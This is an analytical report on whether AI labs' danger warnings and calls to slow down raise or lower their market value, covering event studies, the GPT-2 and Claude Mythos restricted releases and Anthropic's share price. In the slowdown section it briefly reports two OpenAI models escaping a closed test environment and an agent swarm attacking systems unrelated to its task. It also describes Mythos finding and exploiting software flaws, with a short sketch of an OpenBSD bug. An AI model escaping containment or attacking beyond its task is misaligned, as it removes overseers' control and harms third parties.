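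AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the November low and the recovery at the end of the month. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that joining the Nasdaq 100 could lift the price further. Funds that copy the index have to buy the shares of any company that joins, whatever their managers think of AI. The latest price in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) implies a close of about $121 on December 3. The shares rose 68% from the low to the record in less than two weeks. Even a fairly large effect from the warnings would be hard to notice among swings of that size.

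### What investors say about extinction

In September 2026, just after several people at Anthropic had said publicly that AI might destroy humanity, Peck (2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*) asked Naveen Sarma, an S&P analyst, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He answered "No" and said the question didn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were thinking more about revenue, given how fast the labs had grown. If they are right, warnings about extinction don't change valuations much.

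Peck also describes an argument that danger is good for AI companies. If models are powerful enough to threaten everyone, governments and businesses that could once choose whether to buy AI will have to buy it to defend themselves. This differs from criti-hype because the extra money would come from frightened customers, and investors would only be predicting what those customers do. The spending would benefit every company that sells AI defenses, including those that never warn about the danger. The argument makes sense for cyberattacks, which AI can help to stop. It makes much less sense for extinction, unless buying more AI would help prevent it.

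Singh thought the attention itself was useful, calling it "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would shrink existing shareholders' part of the company.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, said the offering "must be paused" for an investigation into Coxon's claims. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked for more scrutiny of the risks before the public could buy the shares, but the sale went ahead.

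Anthropic's existing dispute with the government gave investors another reason to worry. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wouldn't allow certain uses, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in September an appeals court panel upheld the label. The dispute shows that a safety policy can cost a lab government business, but refusing certain uses of a product is different from warning about AI.

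Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried far less about the end of humanity than about an ordinary but expensive failure. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its stock market value in 2024 after its faulty software update crashed computers around the world. His view fits the theory that an accident a lab must pay for should hurt its share price more than a disaster that would ruin every other investment too.

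After the listing, analysts again talked mostly about money. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook said the price already included most of the growth that Anthropic plans, and BNN Bloomberg put the valuation at about 40 times the past year's sales. These views come from a few people reporters chose to call, some of whom advise investors but don't manage money. Fund managers may also prefer to talk about revenue because it sounds more professional than talking about AI ending the world. None of the people Peck interviewed said how much more or less they would pay for a lab because of its warnings.

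## Statistical studies of prices around AI announcements

The analysts Peck interviewed had the impression that talk of extinction hardly affects what investors pay. Economists can test such impressions with an event study, which compares how prices moved around a dated event with how they would probably have moved without it. Most event studies of AI news use the release of a new model as the event. They measure the prices of government bonds or other companies' shares, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time.

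### How an event study works

The researcher starts with the event date, which should be the first day on which investors could have acted on the news. She then chooses a window of trading days around it. A wide window captures leaks and slow reactions, but it also lets in more unrelated news. From several months of earlier prices, she estimates how the share usually moves with the market, which gives her an expected return for each day in the window. The difference is the abnormal return:

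abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how much the share usually moves, in percent, when the market moves 1%, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move.

The head of a hypothetical listed AI company, with an α of zero and a β of 1.5, says on a Tuesday that AGI is two years away.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
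|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.5% | +2.5% | +4.0% |
| Wednesday | −0.2% | −0.3% | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| Total | −0.8% | −1.2% | +3.1% | +4.3% |

To find out whether 4.3% is unusual, the researcher repeats the calculation for randomly chosen placebo dates. If 80 of 1,000 placebo windows show an abnormal return at least that large in either direction, chance alone would produce such a move about 8% of the time. Most economists would want stronger evidence, which they can get by averaging over many events. But if the company always launches a new model on the day it makes a forecast, averaging can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the launch.

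### Which companies gain from AI news

The economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang did the best-known early study, on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used AI to score how much of the work in each occupation a language model could affect, then combined the scores into a measure of each company's exposure. Shares of highly exposed companies rose about 5% relative to less exposed ones, according to a summary in Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). The effect was stronger for companies with valuable data. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" with little publicity, so investors were probably reacting more to the product than to any promise about it.

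Borri and colleagues measure companies' exposure to AI with usage data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. For each American company, they estimate how closely its share price followed the growth of AI use over the previous 13 weeks. They sort the companies into five groups by exposure every week from March 2024 to March 2026. Among large companies, the advertising software maker AppLovin has the highest exposure and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. The chipmaker AMD is also near the bottom, so the most exposed group isn't simply the technology industry.

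Their event study covers 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. The table shows how much the most exposed group outperformed the least exposed, from the release day through the fifth trading day after it. The numbers in brackets are t-statistics, calculated by dividing each estimate by its standard error. Researchers usually want a value of about 2 or more.

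| What the calculation allows for | Releases by the five leading developers | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73% (3.3) | 0.98% (2.6) |
| Movements of the whole market | 1.23% (2.1) | 0.71% (1.8) |
| Also company size and how cheap the shares are | 0.73% (1.4) | 0.43% (1.4) |
| Also profitability and investment | 0.75% (1.4) | 0.24% (0.7) |
| Also the tendency of recent winners to keep winning | 0.93% (1.8) | 0.25% (0.7) |

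The adjustments cut the 1.7% gap roughly in half, to 0.9%, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Major releases probably change investors' views about which companies AI will help, but the evidence is weaker than the unadjusted figure suggests. News also seems to leak before major releases, since the gap is about 3.5% when measured from five days beforehand, and roughly half of that appears before the release.

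Over the whole two years, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by 60.4 basis points (0.604 percentage points) a week, or about 37% a year compounded. When Borri and colleagues exclude weeks with a major release from any of the five leading developers, the gap is still 34.3 basis points, more than half its full size. This fits the view that investors learn about AI mainly by watching people use it.

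The gap also doesn't shrink when they allow for Google searches about AI, as it should if public excitement were driving it. But searches may poorly reflect how excited professional investors are, and the data cover only two years, an unusual period when AI shares were soaring. The extra return could also compensate investors for the risk of holding companies whose fortunes depend on AI.

### DeepSeek, Claude Cowork and COBOL

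On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. On January 27, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, the most any company had lost in one day. Investors worried that labs would need fewer chips than expected. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) uses the crash as an example of how long investors can take to understand a release.

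The claim that frightened investors dated from late December, before R1's release, when DeepSeek said that the final training run of an earlier model, V3, cost less than $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell only after DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded on Apple's American store, so some investors may have been reacting to the attention rather than to the claim. A study with a window of one day on either side of R1's release would have missed the crash. The case also shows that an impressive capability claim can lower the value of AI companies if it implies that AI will be cheap.

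A year later, Anthropic's announcements hurt the shares of companies whose products AI might replace. On January 30, 2026, it released add-ons for Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work, including one for legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. On February 3, shares in software, financial data and asset management companies lost about $285 billion, by Bloomberg's count. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%. Investors were reacting to a product anyone could try, as well as to what Anthropic said about it. The fall came too late to set the price of Anthropic's February funding round, since newspapers had reported in early January that the company would be valued at $350 billion before the new money.

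Later that month, investors reacted to an announcement that was much closer to a pure claim. Anthropic wrote that its coding tool, which had been on sale since 2025, could speed up the replacement of COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks still depend on. Shares in IBM, which earns a lot from these old systems, fell about 13% on February 23.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a small event study of this episode. Over the three trading days centered on February 24, eight companies that maintain or modernize old systems fell 6.4% relative to seven large software and cloud companies. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies fell 2.6%, even though cheaper modernization should help them. Other news probably pushed their shares down and could have affected the first group too.

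The study also has two design problems. It focuses on February 24 partly because that date produced the sharpest difference between companies, which makes a large result more likely. Its comparison group also includes Salesforce and Adobe, which investors feared AI might replace too. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* describes the findings as exploratory, and that seems right. Still, the fall in IBM's share price is a good reason to think that a lab's statements can move prices without a new product. It doesn't show whether the statements made Anthropic itself more valuable.

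### Government bonds around model releases

A government bond pays fixed amounts, so AI can't raise its payments the way it might raise a company's profits. If bond prices change when a lab releases a model, investors may be revising their expectations for the whole economy. Andrews and Farboodi study 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the annual returns bond buyers can expect, fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

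To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of placebo dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 13% of the time with a window of 30 days. Another test, which shifts the bond prices in time instead of changing the release dates, gives 8% and 15%.

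The pattern is clearer when the releases are separated by what people learned from them. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around releases in the first group. With the shorter window, chance would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Dropping any one release makes little difference, so the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, four days before GPT-4 came out, can't explain the whole pattern.

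This suggests that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but the direction is the opposite of what the simple interest-rate argument predicts. In a standard model, the average release would have lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

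One explanation, from Maresca, is that most savers may not share in the growth. Another, based on Caballero's work, is that the gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save much of the money and so push up bond prices. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, gives a third explanation, that faster growth would increase US tax revenue much more than government spending and so make the government's debts safer.

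Andrews and Farboodi estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth could lower yields by about 70 basis points, though they give a figure of 101 elsewhere in the article. Using the lower figure, only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth would be needed to explain the 9-basis-point fall they report around releases, which makes the size of the effect easier to believe. But if investors thought US debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, and they find no clear change in it.

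Björkegren complicates these explanations by adding more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Fifteen trading days after a release, yields on 30-year bonds were 13 to 18 basis points below trend for closed models and 11 to 15 basis points above trend for open ones. The difference is statistically strong, but the rise after open releases is less certain, and the average effect over all 47 releases is close to zero.

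Open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of AGI shifted by similar amounts around releases of both, so progress toward AGI is unlikely to be the only reason yields moved. Perhaps investors expect open models to lead many more companies to borrow and invest, which would push rates up. Releases may also have coincided with other news. The two studies also disagree about the forecasts, since Björkegren doesn't find that yields responded differently when the expected date of AGI moved earlier.

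Even if closed releases lower yields, the benefit to a lab would be modest. If a fall of 10 basis points in bond yields passed fully into the discount rate in Peterson's formula, it would raise the value of a lab's cash flows after year ten by about 2%. Share prices also show little general boost. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved the same way around releases as around placebo dates. This is compatible with Borri and colleagues' results, because news can help some companies at the expense of others without changing the average.

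### News about AI's dangers

The studies so far concern AI's capabilities. The closest evidence on its dangers comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contain words for both AI and risk. These articles grew from 0.3% to 7.7% of the newspaper's coverage over that period. Shen used software to find recurring topics in them and matched the topics to seven kinds of risk from a list compiled at MIT.

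Unlike an event study, her method estimates how sensitive each company's shares are to unexpected changes in the amount of news about a given risk, then tests whether the more sensitive shares earn different returns in the following month. If they do, economists say the risk is "priced", meaning investors want compensation for bearing it. Of the risks she studied, only misinformation was consistently priced. After the usual adjustments, the shares most sensitive to news about it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive. Before the adjustments, the gap was 0.43%, which could easily be due to chance.

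Shen's "misinformation" category is misleadingly named. It drew on a single topic, which was mostly about elections, government policy and AI regulation. Coverage peaked around events such as the passage of Europe's AI Act and the White House order on AI. Shen thinks investors were responding to clearer policy. The result also holds in the years before ChatGPT.

Even that interpretation may be wrong. When Shen measured the same shares again a month later, the difference in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups had shrunk by about 95%. Shares that barely respond to a kind of news are unlikely to earn large extra returns because of that response, so the returns may have some other cause.

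The results provide almost no evidence about how investors respond to warnings that AI could escape human control. Shen's list has a category for the safety and failures of AI systems, but she couldn't test it because none of the topics matched it. The articles included one about a "godfather of AI" who was still worried about human extinction, but the software never grouped such stories into a topic of their own. So the results don't show that investors ignore this danger. Her method also couldn't show whether a particular warning raised or lowered a share price on the day it came out, which is what the criti-hype hypothesis is about.

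### Separating words from products

None of these studies separates the effect of a lab's claims from the effect of its products. On the day of a release, investors learn how good the model is, what it costs and what the lab's leaders predict, so market prices reflect all three together. The COBOL episode comes closest to isolating the effect of a claim, but it is only one case, and the claim was a narrow one about a useful tool rather than a forecast of AGI.

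Adding more releases won't solve this, and it makes the windows around them overlap more. Sixteen of the 30 release dates in Andrews and Farboodi's sample fall in 2025, so a six-week window around one release often contains several others. Narrower windows would overlap less but would miss news that leaks beforehand.

A better study would collect statements that labs made on days when they released nothing, sort them into claims about capabilities, warnings of danger and calls to slow down, and compare the price movements that followed each kind. Until recently no suitable price existed, because Google DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet and the private labs' valuations changed only every few months, usually after a lot of other news.

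Anthropic's listing makes such a study possible, but it will take time. If its shares have abnormal returns of about 5% on a typical day, which is plausible given the double-digit moves in its first two weeks, the average across 30 statements would have a standard error of about 0.9%. A researcher could then reliably detect only an effect larger than about 1.8%, or $27 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A study of 30 statements might well find no effect even if each one raised or lowered Anthropic's value by $20 billion.

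## Danger warnings at product launches: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026, each lab said its model was too dangerous to release in full. Such a warning is hard to tell from an advertisement, because readers learn from it that the model is powerful and that they can't have it. Both labs raised large sums within months.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

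OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, on February 14, 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth that size, but held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, and called the decision to withhold it an experiment. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while making its results harder to check.

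OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then others had rebuilt it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy in June but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 of free computing from Google. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey it cited, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. The delay may have prevented some abuse, but the danger from this model looks small in hindsight.

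Less than a month after the warning, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The warning can't have been the reason for the new company, because the founders had been discussing a for-profit since 2017. Microsoft was also motivated by fear of falling behind Google. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large models. GPT-2 probably helped persuade Microsoft that OpenAI could train such models, but it would have done so without the warning.

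### What Anthropic announced

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it made a similar decision seven years later. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that other developers would soon have similar models and that the damage "could be severe". The announcement also reported that Mythos had the highest scores of any model on several coding tests.

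Anthropic's Project Glasswing aimed to give defenders a head start. Its eleven outside partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

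*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described some of the flaws in detail. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When an OpenBSD machine sends data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. An attacker could report a position so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD would then treat the position as both before the gap and after the last piece received. It would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, produced this finding and several dozen others.

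The bigger change was in the model's ability to exploit a flaw once it had found one. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

### What outsiders could check

At first, outsiders could check very little of this. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the others would have helped attackers. For some of those, Anthropic published a hash of its report, which is a string of characters computed from the text. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had the same text in April, but not that the flaw is serious or that thousands more exist. Anthropic's evidence for the thousands was a sample of 198 reports. Contractors it hired reviewed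 them and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. One test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish the test, and did so in three of ten attempts. But no one was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

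### "Fear-based marketing"

On the Core Memory podcast, in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Ding quotes the remark and uses the Mythos case as the main example in a model of warnings and rivals. Altman was describing a competitor, and his own lab, OpenAI, had held back GPT-2 and was about to restrict another model. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small group of companies.

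In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had less to gain, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

Many skeptics relied on experiments by Stanislav Fort, whose company, Aisle, sells a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicized. All eight spotted a flaw that lets an attacker take over a FreeBSD server, although only one worked out the whole OpenBSD problem. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that these models had a lot of help, including being told which part of the code to examine, which Mythos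 had to find itself.

Fort later ran a fairer test at a critic's suggestion. He gave six models the FreeBSD code after its developers had fixed it, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they still reported a vulnerability. At that rate, a search through 9,000 sound functions would produce about 6,000 false alarms, though the rate for ordinary code might be lower, because the repaired code looks much like the flawed version. Fort concludes that the system around a model, which filters out such errors, matters more than the model. His company sells that kind of system, but he published the transcripts, so others can check his results.

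Fort also wrote that the kind of results Anthropic described "are real", which is the best reply to the accusation of marketing. If the flaws existed, the software's maintainers needed time to fix them before attackers had the same tool. The independent developer Simon Willison found this convincing on the day of the announcement, and titled his piece *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The argument justifies restricting the model and telling the maintainers better than it justifies the publicity, though publicity may have helped persuade other companies to check their own software.

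### What later evidence showed

In May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the partners' total at more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and serious. At that rate the final count would be nearly 3,900, so Anthropic was right about "thousands". But the model had overrated many of the flaws, and the small sample from April had made its ratings look more reliable than they were.

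The people who maintain the software were more skeptical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both, the model called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed one of five findings from Mythos as a vulnerability. Garrity, who works for a security company, still considers such AI tools very useful. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes while its detailed ledger listed 202, which supports Schneier's complaint about transparency.

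By November 2, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or about one in eight, according to Anthropic (2026). These figures include flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic had said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The maintainers' difficulty keeping up suggests that defenders did need advance notice, but that notice alone wasn't enough.

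Mythos's head start was short. By April 30 the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, and found it comparable to Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. Schneier's claim that Mythos wasn't better than other models was therefore more defensible in late May than it would have been in early April. The Institute then reported that a newer version of Mythos had moved ahead again, completing the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and solving a second simulation that no model had finished before. This doesn't show that Anthropic's warning hurried OpenAI, which was already finalizing its restricted model on April 7.

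### Security shares and government controls

Investors couldn't decide whether Mythos was good or bad for security companies. When a draft of the announcement leaked in late March, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each fell more than 5% in a day. On April 7, Anthropic named both as partners and their shares surged, giving CrowdStrike its best day in over six months, according to Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge*. Two days later, software shares fell broadly, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026), and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that security companies fell too.

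CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks then each gained more than 70% between April and the end of May, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*. Investors apparently no longer saw Mythos mainly as a competitor, but as a reason for everyone to buy more protection. An event study could have found a gain or a loss from the same news, depending on which days it covered. These price movements are also weak evidence of Anthropic's own value, which no market was pricing at the time.

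Amodei also used the warning politically, making Mythos his leading example in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of why AI needs binding regulation. He proposed that the most powerful models be tested by outside experts and that the government be able to block any that present unacceptable risks. These rules would apply to Anthropic's products as well as its rivals'.

Export controls also did Anthropic more immediate harm by interrupting access to two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, until June 30. The security company Fluid Attacks reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from July 1 but at first restored Mythos 5 only for some American organizations. The government might have acted without Anthropic's April warning, since it could learn about the models' abilities from tests. But the harm from such a restriction can outweigh what a lab gains by impressing investors.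 This one probably came too late to affect the May funding round.

### Did the warning raise Anthropic's value?

The warning came between Anthropic's February and May funding rounds, and the company's valuation rose by $585 billion between the two. Figures collected by Peterson show that its sales rose even faster.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $380 billion | $965 billion | 2.5 times as high |
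| Revenue run rate | $14 billion | Above $47 billion | At least 3.4 times as high |
| Revenue multiple | About 27 | At most about 20.5 | Down by at least 24% |

At February's ratio of valuation to sales, the company would have been valued at almost $1.28 trillion in May, so sales growth is more than enough to account for the rise. This is evidence against the simplest version of the marketing theory, in which fear of Mythos made investors pay more for the company regardless of its sales.

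The multiple might still have fallen further without the warning. If it would have dropped to 18, Anthropic would have been worth $846 billion, so the warning added $119 billion. If it would have dropped only to 22, the warning reduced Anthropic's valuation by $69 billion. Investors also learned from the same announcement that Mythos was excellent at ordinary programming, which was a good reason to pay more even if they ignored the danger.

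The warning could also have increased sales. Customers might have concluded that Anthropic made the best models, or become frightened enough to buy protection. The run rate and the valuation would then have risen together, and the multiple might not have changed. There is some sign that the warning did increase sales. In May Anthropic said that Project Glasswing had prompted many other organizations to check their software with models already for sale. By then it was also selling Claude Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws.

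The timing suggests that any such increase was small compared with Anthropic's overall growth. Anthropic announced a run rate above $30 billion on April 6, the day before the warning, so roughly half of the increase since February had already happened. The run rate grew by about 54% per month before the warning, and by about 57% in the month after it if the May figure dates from the first week of May. A large number of new orders should have sped up growth more clearly, though the figures are too rough to rule out a modest acceleration.

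Even a modest effect could be valuable. If the warning brought in 5% of the increase in revenue, or about $1.7 billion a year, it would account for about $34 billion of the May valuation at a multiple of 20.5. That is only about 6% of the rise in valuation, but it would far exceed the $100 million of free credits, even after subtracting the sales Anthropic lost by keeping its best model from most customers.

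## Calls to slow down and how markets responded

When Anthropic warned about Mythos, it held back that model but remained free to keep building better ones. If companies act on a call to slow down, they buy fewer chips and release their best products later, so such a call gives investors a more definite reason to sell than the Mythos warning did.

### Two statements in 2023

"Pause Giant AI Experiments," an open letter published on March 22, 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, released eight days earlier, for at least six months. If the labs refused, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. None of the leading labs announced a pause.

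On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed the pause letter, but all three signed this statement. It was a warning about danger with no call to slow down, so a lab's chief executive risked much less by signing it.

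AI labs raised a great deal of money in the months that followed. Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, and a younger lab, Inflection, raised $1.3 billion in June. The French lab Mistral, founded that spring, raised €105 million within weeks. Musk publicly launched xAI in July, and by the end of October Amazon and Google had pledged to invest in Anthropic.

This order of events doesn't show that the statements attracted the money. Microsoft had already agreed in January to invest billions more in OpenAI. Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on May 30, the day the extinction statement came out, but investors were reacting to the company's sales forecast from six days earlier. Nvidia had forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, while analysts had expected about $7 billion. ChatGPT's popularity is a simpler explanation for most of the year's investment. The boom also doesn't show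 that investors are indifferent to calls for a slowdown, because the companies that would have had to stop had not agreed to do so.

### From the July letter to the September essay

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. A blogger who missed the chance to sign worried that the labs couldn't easily slow down, because they had "to pay off their debts to justify their valuations" (*We Should Slow Down*, 2026).

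Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped Coxon's warning spread, since most Americans had turned against new data centers earlier in the year. He points out that a claim can spread this way whether or not it is true.

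On Saturday, September 12, Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, whereas a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones.

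His plan has three steps:

1. Labs give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which would help outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't slow anything down. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

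Altman and Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the call. Whether a slowdown would serve Amodei's commercial interest depends heavily on whether other labs slow down too. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone might preserve Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic would probably lose that lead if it slowed down alone.

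President Trump refused to help, saying that he didn't want to lose America's edge over China and that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that he also called the danger "a hoax".

### Monday, September 14

Markets were closed when Amodei published. On Monday, AI shares fell around the world, but shares in several of the companies that spend the most on AI rose.

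| Group | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| Chip companies | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD −4.4%, Micron and Sandisk about −5%, Intel −5.6%, Marvell −7.3% |
| Large buyers of chips (morning prices) | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% |
| Software companies | Adobe +5.3%, Intuit +5.5%, Autodesk +7.8% |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | −2% |
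| S&P 500 index | −0.5% |

The main index of American chip shares fell 5.9%, according to the Korean report *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026), which is also the source for most of the chip companies' closing figures. The software, SoftBank and SpaceX figures are from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so it lost roughly $175 billion of market value, less than a third of its loss on the day of the DeepSeek crash.

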